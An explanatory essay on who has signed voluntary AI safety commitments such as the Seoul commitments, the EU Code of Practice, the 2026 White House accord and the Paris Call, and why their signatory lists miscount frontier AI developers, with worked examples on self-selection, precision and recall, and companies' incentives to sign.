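# Who signs voluntary AI safety commitments, and why signatory lists miscount frontier AI developers

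## The signatory lists and the developers they are taken to count

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by companies about how they will test, secure or report on the AI systems they build. Since 2023, governments have collected most of these promises, often at a summit or a meeting with a head of state, and have published signatory lists naming the companies that agreed. Officials and journalists often treat a signatory list as a list of frontier AI developers, meaning the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day.

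Britain and South Korea encouraged this reading when they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), states that the signatories "represent the most significant AI technology companies around the world".

Twenty companies have now signed the Seoul commitments, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Samsung, IBM, the South Korean search company Naver and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 have also signed, though none of these four is known for a model that competes with OpenAI's or Google's. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the strongest model developers in China, have not signed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described most Chinese companies as "conspicuously absent" and counted Zhipu as the only Chinese frontier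 company on the list at that point. Using the list to count frontier AI developers therefore wrongly includes some companies and omits others. How many of each depends on what makes a company a frontier developer, and people use at least three tests.

### Three tests for a frontier AI developer

One test of which signatories count as frontier developers is the wording of the commitment itself. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that can do many different jobs and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this excludes a model slightly worse than the best. The bar also rises as the best models improve, so a model that met it in May 2024 would have failed it a year later without changing. The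 text sets no numerical threshold and appoints nobody to decide which models qualify, so in practice each company judges its own. Every reference to models in the commitments means frontier models only, and this scope clause can leave a signatory with hardly any duties.

Small changes in wording can greatly change which developers count as frontier developers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records such a change in an earlier American pledge. In July 2023 the promises covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. No model then on the market met that description. By September the White House had replaced the industry frontier with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Under that wording, even a firm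 with one small model has its own frontier, and its promises apply to any more powerful model it builds.

Lawmakers prefer to count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while it trains a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a law of 2025 on frontier AI, sets its line for a "frontier model" at more than 10^26, ten times higher, and adds later rounds of fine-tuning to the sum. A company can work out its own total before release, which is the attraction of the method. The usual rule of thumb for a language model is

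operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) at work on each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text, or tokens, in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, its model of December 2024. The product is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the European line and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Going by that model alone, DeepSeek was not a frontier developer in either jurisdiction. Yet the company's own test results put V3 level with the leading American models of the time.

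That mismatch is the argument for measuring capability directly. A researcher gives many models the same tests, ranks them, and counts as a frontier developer any company whose best model is within some margin of the top, measured in points or in months behind the leader. This is closest to what most people mean by "frontier developer", but choosing the tests and the margin takes judgement, and the ranking omits models that a company keeps to itself unless the company reports on them. A specialist can also lead its own field and still rank low. Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image-generating models, would do poorly on a test of general-purpose reasoning, but it has signed two of the pledges described below.

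### The main lists

The White House collected the earliest of these pledges in 2023, under President Biden. Seven companies signed in July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024, after it launched Apple Intelligence, bringing the total to 16. Their eight commitments included red-teaming their models (attacking them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour), protecting model weights (the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model), and helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise about model weights is an odd one to ask of companies that mostly do not develop models.

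The Seoul commitments followed in May 2024, with 16 signatories. They promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models, in time for the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a page kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks which signatories have published a framework. The British government extended the list on 7 February 2025, according to the update note on its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as the chip maker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. Counting Zhipu, which had already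 signed, three of the 20 signatories are Chinese.

Europe's list differs from the others because it is tied to a law. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), published on 10 July 2025, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, matters only to what the Commission calls a "small number of providers", those whose models carry systemic risk. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, plus xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which signed only the safety chapter and must comply with the Act's transparency and copyright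 rules by other means. The 21 are not all frontier developers, because the Code is also open to companies such as Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator, and LINAGORA, a French open-source software firm, which have both signed.

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in February 2026. Despite the title, the two pledges are not about frontier AI in particular. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that the companies will share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and skills, and will strengthen the testing of AI systems across languages and cultures. Fortune (2026) nonetheless ran the news under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*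 names nine companies: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and four Indian firms, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The complete list may be longer. Vaishnaw distinguished the two groups, referring to "leading frontier AI companies, along with India's own innovators".

President Trump's list is the shortest. On 29 September 2026 he signed an accord with executives from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. The companies agreed to four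 layers of control over frontier models: internal monitoring of capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In December the companies accepted dates for carrying it out, starting with external auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) names the same six companies but lists SpaceX where the September reports list xAI, so a count that combined the names would find seven signatories instead of six.

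The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November 2026, has several kinds of signatory. The copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society groups. The signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publishing the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, and accepting independent outside evaluation. The ten companies include Hugging Face, best known as a site where others share their models, and Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters. The declaration is still open to new endorsements, so the count of ten companies may already be out of date.

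The organiser's announcement of the most recent text lists no signatories. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published the ten Dumfries House Principles that grew out of the meeting. They cover human control of AI, honesty and transparency by design, the environment and dignified work, among other things. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to "participants" from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that representatives of the first four were "on hand" for the launch. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier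 model developers*, cites the BBC and calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories", while the headline describes them as "major frontier model developers". There were therefore three versions of who was involved on the day of publication, and LaCasse's treats companies as having signed a pledge when their representatives had helped with a text or attended a reception.

### Who is on which list

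The table covers the four lists since 2024 whose signatories are certain enough to compare. It counts xAI and SpaceX as one company. The EU Code signatories are those listed in September 2026, and the Paris Call signatories come from the Canadian copy.

| Company | Seoul commitments (20) | EU Code (21, plus xAI for one chapter) | White House accord of 2026 (6) | Paris Call (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
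| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Black Forest Labs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
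| Domyn | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 01.AI, G42, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

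All six signatories of the White House accord are also on the Seoul list. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are on all four lists. Of the 36 companies that have signed at least one of these pledges, 23 have signed only one. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House in September, but none of them is on the Canadian copy of the Paris Call from six weeks later. The three Chinese signatories appear only on the Seoul list.

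In the autumn of 2026, official lists could be used to support counts of 6, 10, 20 or 21 frontier AI developers.

### Self-selection, precision and recall

Suppose a town's tourist office offers a "Good Food" badge to any restaurant that applies and promises to cook with care. A visitor counts twelve restaurants with badges and concludes that the town has twelve good restaurants.

The number of badges depends on which restaurants apply. A new café with empty tables has good reason to apply, while a busy restaurant may not bother. A chain might apply for all its branches because head office wants the badges. Statisticians call this self-selection. When members decide, at least in part, whether to join a group, the group may not resemble the population it came from. If the tourist office had picked one restaurant in ten at random and inspected those, the visitor could multiply the number of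 good ones by ten and get a fair estimate of the total. That doesn't work with applications, because good and bad restaurants apply at different rates, and the visitor can't tell those rates from the badges.

To learn how wrong the badge count is, somebody has to eat at every restaurant in town and write down the good ones without looking at the windows. Such an independent list is a reference set. Say that it also comes to twelve, and that six of the twelve have a badge. Two fractions then describe the badge scheme:

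precision = good restaurants with a badge ÷ all restaurants with a badge = 6 ÷ 12 = 50%

recall = good restaurants with a badge ÷ all good restaurants = 6 ÷ 12 = 50%

Low precision means the list includes names that do not belong, and low recall means names are missing. The visitor's total was exactly right, but half the restaurants counted were the wrong ones. For any list that shares at least one name with the reference set, the list's length divided by the reference set's length equals recall divided by precision. Whenever precision and recall are equal, the total is right, however low they both are. A plausible number of signatories is therefore not evidence that the right companies have signed.

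Now suppose a stricter badge that only five restaurants display, all of them good. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 5 ÷ 12, or about 42%, because it misses seven of the town's 12 good restaurants. Like the first badge, long, open lists such as Seoul's and the EU Code's risk including names that do not belong. The White House accord has only six names, so it is more at risk of omitting developers that should be counted.

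Scoring a signatory list requires applying one of the three tests to every developer, whether or not it signed, and the choice of test changes the score. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek's best model was V3. The company was not a frontier developer by the European compute threshold, so its absence from the Seoul list did not reduce the list's recall, the share of frontier developers that had signed. But DeepSeek had a strong claim to be one by measured capability, and by that test its absence lowered recall.

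For several of these pledges, a government chose which companies to approach before any company chose whether to sign. A company missing from the published list may have refused or may never have been invited, and the list doesn't show which. Unless DeepSeek or the organiser has given a reason for the company's absence from the Seoul list, any explanation is an inference.

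## How a company gets onto a list, and how lists are kept

A company's name reaches a signatory list in three steps. Somebody has to ask the company, or at least open a form that it can fill in. The company then has to agree. Finally, whoever keeps the list has to add the name and leave it there. A name that fails at any step never appears, so the chance of finding a given company on the list is

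P(listed) = P(asked) × P(signs, if asked) × P(recorded, if signed).

The company decides only the middle term. Take an imaginary government that invites AI companies to a summit in its own capital. A domestic firm with a middling model has a 90% chance of an invitation and, once invited, a 60% chance of signing. A foreign firm with a much better model is keener and would sign 90% of the time, but its chance of an invitation is only 20%. Officials record 95% of signatures correctly, whoever signs. With these invented numbers:

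home-country firm: 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51

foreign firm: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17

The weaker firm is three times as likely to appear, although the stronger one was more willing to sign.

On the same numbers, a journalist who treats every absence as a refusal would usually be right about the domestic firm and almost always wrong about the foreign one. If the domestic firm is absent, there is a 74% chance that it refused (0.36 out of a total chance of absence of about 0.49). If the foreign firm is absent, the chance that it refused is about 2%, and in 97% of cases nobody asked it to sign.

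In practice the steps affect one another. An organiser who expects a company to refuse may never ask it, and then the company's reluctance lowers the first term instead of the second. Willingness to sign depends on the text as much as on the company. Meta refused to sign the EU Code but signed the White House accord of 2026 a year later, so its probability of signing one text can't be assumed to hold for another.

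### Closed invitations and open forms

The EU Code is the easiest of the main lists to join. A week after publishing it, the Commission's AI Office invited every provider of a general-purpose model to sign. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a company only has to email a form signed by someone with authority to bind it, such as a senior executive. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), any "potential future provider" can also sign, so a signatory need not have built a model yet. The Commission set no deadline, though it asked companies with a model already on the market to sign before 1 August 2025. Even a company with no plans for a high-risk model can sign the safety chapter, if it names the models it will apply the chapter to.

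For this list, P(asked) is close to 1 for any company that has heard of the Code, so selection happens almost entirely at the second and third steps.

An open form can attract many kinds of companies. *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, from the civil-society digital policy project CADE, reports on a companion code about marking and labelling AI-generated material. The European Commission describes about half of the signatories as small and recent companies, and its examples of signatories include Bulgari, Iberdrola and Lufthansa. The list is clearly not a count of frontier AI developers. The mix of signatories can't be attributed to the open form alone, however, because the code also covers companies that merely use generative AI, which far outnumber model builders.

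Companies joined the Seoul, New Delhi and White House lists by invitation. The UK government's page for the Seoul commitments has documents and a log of updates, but no application form. Neither Britain nor South Korea appears to have published the names of the companies it approached or the criteria it used, so outsiders have to guess how companies were chosen from the final list of signatories. The headline of the British press release, which describes the companies as "spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East", suggests that the hosts wanted geographic spread. If so, the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, would have had a better chance of an invitation than another San Francisco start-up. No official has confirmed this.

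The Paris Call falls between the two methods. Heads of government and chief executives signed it after discussions the same day. A company that missed the meeting can still join, but others have already settled the text.

### Do hosts favour their own companies?

If organisers tend to invite companies from their own country, those companies should appear on that country's list and seldom on others. The table checks this against five lists. It uses the nine names telecomlive reported for New Delhi and the Canadian copy for Paris.

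| List | Host | Signatories from the host's territory | Of those, also on a list hosted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, first version | South Korea, with Britain | 2 of 16 (Naver, Samsung) | None |
| New Delhi commitments | India | 4 of 9 (BharatGen, Gnani, Sarvam, Soket AI) | None |
| White House accord of 2026 | United States | 6 of 6 | All six |
| Paris Call | France | 1 of 10 (Mistral AI) | Mistral AI |
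| EU Code, September 2026 | European Union | At least 8 of 21 | Mistral AI |

The Korean and Indian rows fit the pattern best. All six companies in them signed a pledge in their own country and none of the others in the table. The American row can't test the pattern, because so many of the strongest developers are American that a fair organiser might also have ended up with six American companies.

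Several facts count against a strong host effect. Of the nine companies that appear on the Seoul list but on none of the other three lists since 2024 in the earlier comparison, seven signed outside their home countries. The United Arab Emirates, which did not host the summit, had two companies among the first 16, as many as South Korea. Britain co-hosted the summit but had none, unless one counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google.

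Anybody could apply to sign the EU Code, so favouritism in the invitations cannot explain why at least eight of its 21 full signatories are European: Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI and Pleias. European firms probably had more reason to sign, since their customers are in Europe and the AI Act applies to them from the start. Companies in Seoul and New Delhi may also have differed in their willingness to sign. A Korean company invited by the Korean government might be readier to agree than an American one, in which case part of the host-country pattern would come from companies' decisions to accept.

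Any advantage in Paris went to European companies in general. Four of the ten companies on the Canadian copy are European, but only Mistral AI is French. (Hugging Face has French founders but is headquartered in New York.) A company evidently did not need its home government to sign either, because Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian, and neither Germany nor Italy is on the Canadian or the Dutch copy.

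India is the only host whose minister came close to stating a motive. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), a Press Trust of India story, quotes Vaishnaw, the IT minister, as saying that the pledge puts India at the forefront of "a Global South-led perspective on AI governance". A list of five American companies would have been poor support for that claim. But Vaishnaw was explaining the pledge as a whole, and the story gives no reason for choosing these four start-ups over other Indian firms. A host effect on invitations is likely for India, while the case for South Korea rests on only two of 16 names.

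### The second Seoul pledge

The AI Seoul Summit produced another list, the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), which 14 companies joined on 22 May 2024, the day after the frontier commitments came out. Six of them were Korean. Samsung and Naver had also signed the frontier commitments; the other four were the internet company Kakao, the telecoms operators KT and SK Telecom, and LG AI Research, the LG group's laboratory. The American networking firm Cisco joined in August.

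Eight of the 14 had also signed the frontier commitments. The other six were Adobe, Salesforce and the four additional Korean companies. Eight companies on the frontier list did not join the business one, including Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI.

Unlike the frontier commitments, the business pledge requires no thresholds for intolerable risk. Its signatories promised internal risk management, methods such as watermarking "where appropriate", continued investment in state-of-the-art models, support for start-ups, internships, and AI services for vulnerable groups. They also "recognize" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to develop AI responsibly in line with them. LG AI Research has therefore endorsed the frontier commitments in general terms without being on the list of companies that made them.

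Nobody seems to have explained publicly why the four Korean companies signed one text and not the other. The organisers may have thought them too far from the frontier to ask. That is plausible for a telecoms operator, but less so for LG AI Research, which builds its own family of large language models, EXAONE. By that measure, Samsung did not obviously deserve a place more than LG did. Alternatively, the companies may have been offered both texts and preferred the less demanding one.

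LG, Kakao, KT and SK Telecom signed a public pledge on AI the next day, so they had no general objection to signing one at this summit. Either nobody asked them to join the frontier list, or something in its text put them off, and their absence would mean opposite things in the two cases.

Confusing the two documents can also produce a wrong count. LG AI Research and xAI both signed at Seoul, but they signed different pledges. Combining the two lists, with their later additions, gives 27 companies, seven more than the frontier list alone.

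### How the White House accord was made

Reporters have described in unusual detail how the White House accord of 2026 was made. The idea came from a company that went on to sign it. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported for Semafor that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, gives the rest of the account, drawing on Semafor and Politico. At the dinner, which was for China's president, Xi Jinping, Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and discussed the idea with him. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, about principles that the executives could bring to their next meeting with President Trump, a lunch at the White House on 29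 September. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped to gather support among the guests.

This account depends on anonymous sources. Semafor cited one, whose account two others backed up, and Politico cited five, some of whom may be the same people. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg discussed the accord's purpose on the record, telling reporters outside the White House that it was "a start" and something the whole industry could join.

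The first step in the chain was a guest list and a privately circulated draft. The White House decided who came to lunch, while two of the eventual signatories did much of the asking. A developer with no executive at the lunch had no obvious way to sign that day, however good its models were. Meta drafted the text and could choose duties it was happy to accept, so the second step was hardly in doubt for Meta.

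Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were at the lunch. Because Nadella attended, Microsoft very likely had the chance to sign, so its absence probably arose at the second step. Amazon's case is less clear, because Bezos no longer runs the company and may not have been there to speak for it. OpenAI's signatory was its president, Greg Brockman, so a company did not need to send its chief executive to sign.

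Even at this small event, the number of signatories was unclear at first. Trump told reporters that a large group of AI leaders had signed the accord with him, according to *Read the deal*, an Associated Press story (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The copy he posted online that night included a page of signatures, from which Mascellino names the executives of six companies. Trump's description and the seating chart he also posted gave reason to expect a longer list.

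### What happens to a name after the signature

Recording signatures is mostly clerical work, but it affects the count because organisers publish lists on web pages and edit those pages later.

When the Seoul list grew from 16 names to 20, the British government logged the change as "Additional organisations added", without names or numbers. The log gave the date of the edit, but not when each company agreed. A reference to "the Seoul signatories" without a date could therefore mean either version. The keepers of the Seoul AI Business Pledge kept a better record. They wrote the date Cisco joined, 13 August 2024, beside its name, so a reader can reconstruct the original list from the current one.

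Names can also disappear from a list. On 4 August 2025, the European Commission's page listed 26 signatories of the EU Code, plus xAI. By February 2026, the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29, which fits 28 full signatories and xAI. A copy of the Commission's page saved in April has those 28 names, including two newcomers, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA. By 1 August 2026, the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 plus xAI, and it was the same in September.

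Eight names were no longer on the list: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. None of them is known for a frontier model. One name, AI Studio Delta, was new.

The Commission did not explain on the page why the names disappeared. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Commission also promises public listing only "for those signatories that agree", so a company could leave the page and still be bound by the Code. The Commission may have removed companies that turned out not to provide a general-purpose model, or some of the firms may have closed. The names disappeared between April and 1 August, and on 2 August the AI Office was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. The timing suggests a connection,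 perhaps because small firms reconsidered or officials tidied the list before enforcement began, but both explanations are guesses.

Whatever the reason, the departures made the list look like a better count of frontier developers, though nothing had changed among the frontier developers themselves. If six signatories belonged to the reference set both before and after, precision would rise from 6 ÷ 28 (21%) to 6 ÷ 21 (29%). Recall would not change, because none of the signatories that left were in the reference set.

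A company missing from the EU page might have signed and asked not to be listed, or its signature might be awaiting confirmation, since the European Commission warns that some names "may not appear immediately". Most missing companies have announced nothing, but Meta's absence is easier to interpret because it announced its refusal. Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported the refusal when the first list came out.

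### When official copies disagree

Several governments published the Paris Call, but their copies do not all list the same companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's version lists ten. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, lists nine, omitting Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

Each copy includes names the other lacks, so one copy being older doesn't readily explain the differences. The Dutch copy lists nine governments to Canada's six, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but it omits the civil society groups and the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both copies say, in the same sentence, that the leaders and chief executives listed signed on Monday 9 November 2026. Either at least one copy is incomplete, or somebody added later endorsements without updating that sentence. A copying mistake seems more likely than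 Sakana AI having withdrawn within a day, though it might have, and neither government has attached an explanation.

The text also varies between copies. The Dutch copy lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as areas where signatories want quick results. The French presidency's own version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), also includes "verification", but Canada's does not. The omission is probably minor, because the Canadian text still commits signatories to independent outside evaluation. However, two people could each cite a government website and disagree about what the companies promised, as well as which companies promised it.

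News reports of speeches can also get company names wrong. ThePrint published its New Delhi story automatically from the agency's feed, and the story lists the Indian start-ups as "Sarvam, Bharatjan, Yani and Soket". "Bharatjan" and "Yani" are almost certainly mishearings of BharatGen and Gnani. Anyone building a dataset from that story would get the right number of companies, but would include two that do not seem to exist and leave out two that do.

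### Companies that change their names, merge or arrive late

AI companies change quickly, so a signatory may no longer be the same company, or have the same name, as when it signed. In August 2025 the EU Code's list included a firm called Re-AuditIA. The copy stored in April 2026 had no Re-AuditIA, but it had re-inventa in the same part of the alphabet. The firm appears to have changed its name, though the Commission did not record a change. If so, a program that looked for exact matches between the two lists would wrongly report that one company had left and another had joined. AI Studio Delta could likewise be a new signatory or an old one under another name. The same problem arises with better-known companies, since Zhipu now calls itself Z.ai outside China and Domyn was called iGenius until 2025.

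Mergers are harder to handle, because they change the number of developers as well as their names. xAI signed the Seoul commitments as an independent company and is now part of SpaceX, which is why two names appear in reports of the White House accord.

A developer can leave the frontier and still appear on the list, as Inflection AI did. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, one of Inflection's founders, and most of its staff. Two months later, Inflection and Microsoft both signed the Seoul commitments. The list correctly counts them as two companies, but much of the team that had put Inflection near the frontier was by then working for Microsoft.

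New companies can be missing from a list because it predates them. Black Forest Labs launched in August 2024, too late to be among the first 16 signatories at Seoul, so its absence from that version is not evidence of whether it was willing to sign. The Commission keeps the form for the EU Code open, so the company was able to join by early 2026.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, announced itself on 18 February 2025, eleven days after Britain last updated the Seoul list. Unless the hosts reopen that list, the company will not be asked to sign and so cannot appear on it.

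## Why companies far behind the frontier sign

Samsung, Naver, IBM, G42 and Inflection AI were all well behind the frontier when they signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The hosts may have favoured home companies when choosing whom to invite, but that doesn't explain why the companies accepted. A likely reason is that the commitments concern the world's most capable AI systems, so they require little of a company that is far from building one.

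### When a signature pays

A company that considers only its own interests will sign a commitment when

R + G + M > q × K.

R is the gain to the company's reputation, G is what it gains from regulators, such as lighter paperwork, and M is the access to customers, partners or supplies that signing helps it get. K is the cost of any extra work needed to keep the promise if the duties apply to the company, and q is the chance that they ever will. If a company already tests its models for dangerous abilities, promising to do so adds nothing to K.

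Here is the rule with invented numbers, in millions of dollars, for a laggard (a company far behind the frontier) and a leader.

| | Laggard | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| R, reputation | 4 | 1 |
| G, regulation | 1 | 4 |
| M, market access | 3 | 3 |
| Total gain | 8 | 8 |
| q, chance that the duties apply | 2% | 100% |
| K, cost if they do | 20 | 20 |
| q × K, expected cost | 0.4 | 20 |
| Gain minus expected cost | +7.6 | −12 |

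Both companies would gain the same amount from signing and face the same costs if they built a frontier model, but only the laggard signs. A company breaks even when q, its chance of building a frontier model, is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. With these gains and costs, it would sign if its chance were below 40% and refuse if it were higher, so companies become less willing to sign as they become more capable.

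A leader still gains from signing if it already does three quarters of the promised work, because K then drops from 20 to 5. OpenAI was in a similar position at Seoul. Its head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, pointed out in the UK government's announcement that OpenAI had adopted its own safety framework the year before. The rule therefore predicts that laggards will sign readily, while leaders' decisions will depend on how much of the work they already do and how hard regulators press them.

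No company has published a calculation like this, and executives may never make one. The rule is useful because it directs attention to the wording that sets q, the work behind K, and evidence for each of the three gains.

### Promises that seldom apply

The scope clause of the Seoul commitments keeps q low. In AGORA's copy, references to models "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only", so the duties don't apply to a company behind the frontier until it catches up with the leaders. If it starts two years behind and improves as fast as they do, it will still be two years behind a decade after signing.

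The duty to publish a safety framework is harder to avoid. Under the text, the framework is meant to demonstrate that a signatory develops its frontier models responsibly, so a company without such models could argue that it has nothing to demonstrate. There is less room for that argument under the British announcement, according to which the companies "will each publish safety frameworks". Writing a framework takes staff time whatever the company builds. If it cost the imaginary laggard half a million dollars, signing would still leave the company $7.1 million ahead.

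The American pledge of July 2023, which Inflection signed, set an even higher capability threshold. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits its model-specific promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not cover even OpenAI's GPT-4.

The White House also did not settle whether "current" means the frontier of July 2023 or the frontier at the time of each new release, so it is unclear how long q stays low. Under the first reading, a laggard's q rises each year, because ordinary models eventually overtake GPT-4. Under the second, a laggard may never be covered.

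Some of the American promises mention no particular model, so they applied to every signatory immediately. For example, the companies agreed to join a forum for sharing safety practices and to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". For these promises, q is 1, but K is small because the wording is so loose.

IBM signed the September version, and low q cannot explain why. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) measured each company against its own best model, so IBM's next flagship would fall within scope however far it trailed GPT-4. Either IBM expected the benefits to outweigh the work, or it expected the work to be small. The White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, and a company that expects nobody to check may see no need to incur all of K. Wang and colleagues later gave both IBM and Inflection 0% for securing model weights, but that score records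 a lack of public evidence and doesn't prove that either company neglected the work.

The European Commission lets companies with no systemic-risk model sign the safety chapter of the EU Code for whichever models they name. These companies take on demanding duties that the law does not impose on them. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four dangers that a provider must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also set measurable risk levels in advance and hold back a model until every risk is acceptable.

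A company far behind the frontier chooses which of its models to name, so it could name one small model and leave out the rest. Signing brings it no legal relief, because the EU AI Act's safety duties never applied to it. Its reason for signing is more likely to be reputation, customers or a wish to work carefully. The Commission's public list does not show which small signatories, if any, have taken up this option.

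### Why a signature is a poor signal of capability

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence imagined employers who can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant is. He concluded that education can separate able applicants from weak ones only if able applicants need less money, time or effort to get it.

In his example, a weak worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able worker 2. An amount y of education costs the weak worker y and the able worker only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

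- A weak worker does not bother if 2 − y* < 1, which means y* > 1.
- An able worker does bother if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly.

Safety commitments reverse the costs. Suppose that a promise of size y costs a strong developer y and a weak one y/2, with the same rewards as before. Strong developers sign only if y* is below 1, and weak ones stay away only if y* is above 2. No promise can meet both conditions. A promise below 1 attracts both kinds of company, a promise between 1 and 2 attracts only the weak ones, and a larger promise attracts neither. Halving the cost for weak developers understates the difference, since the laggard's expected cost in the earlier table was a fiftieth of the leader's.

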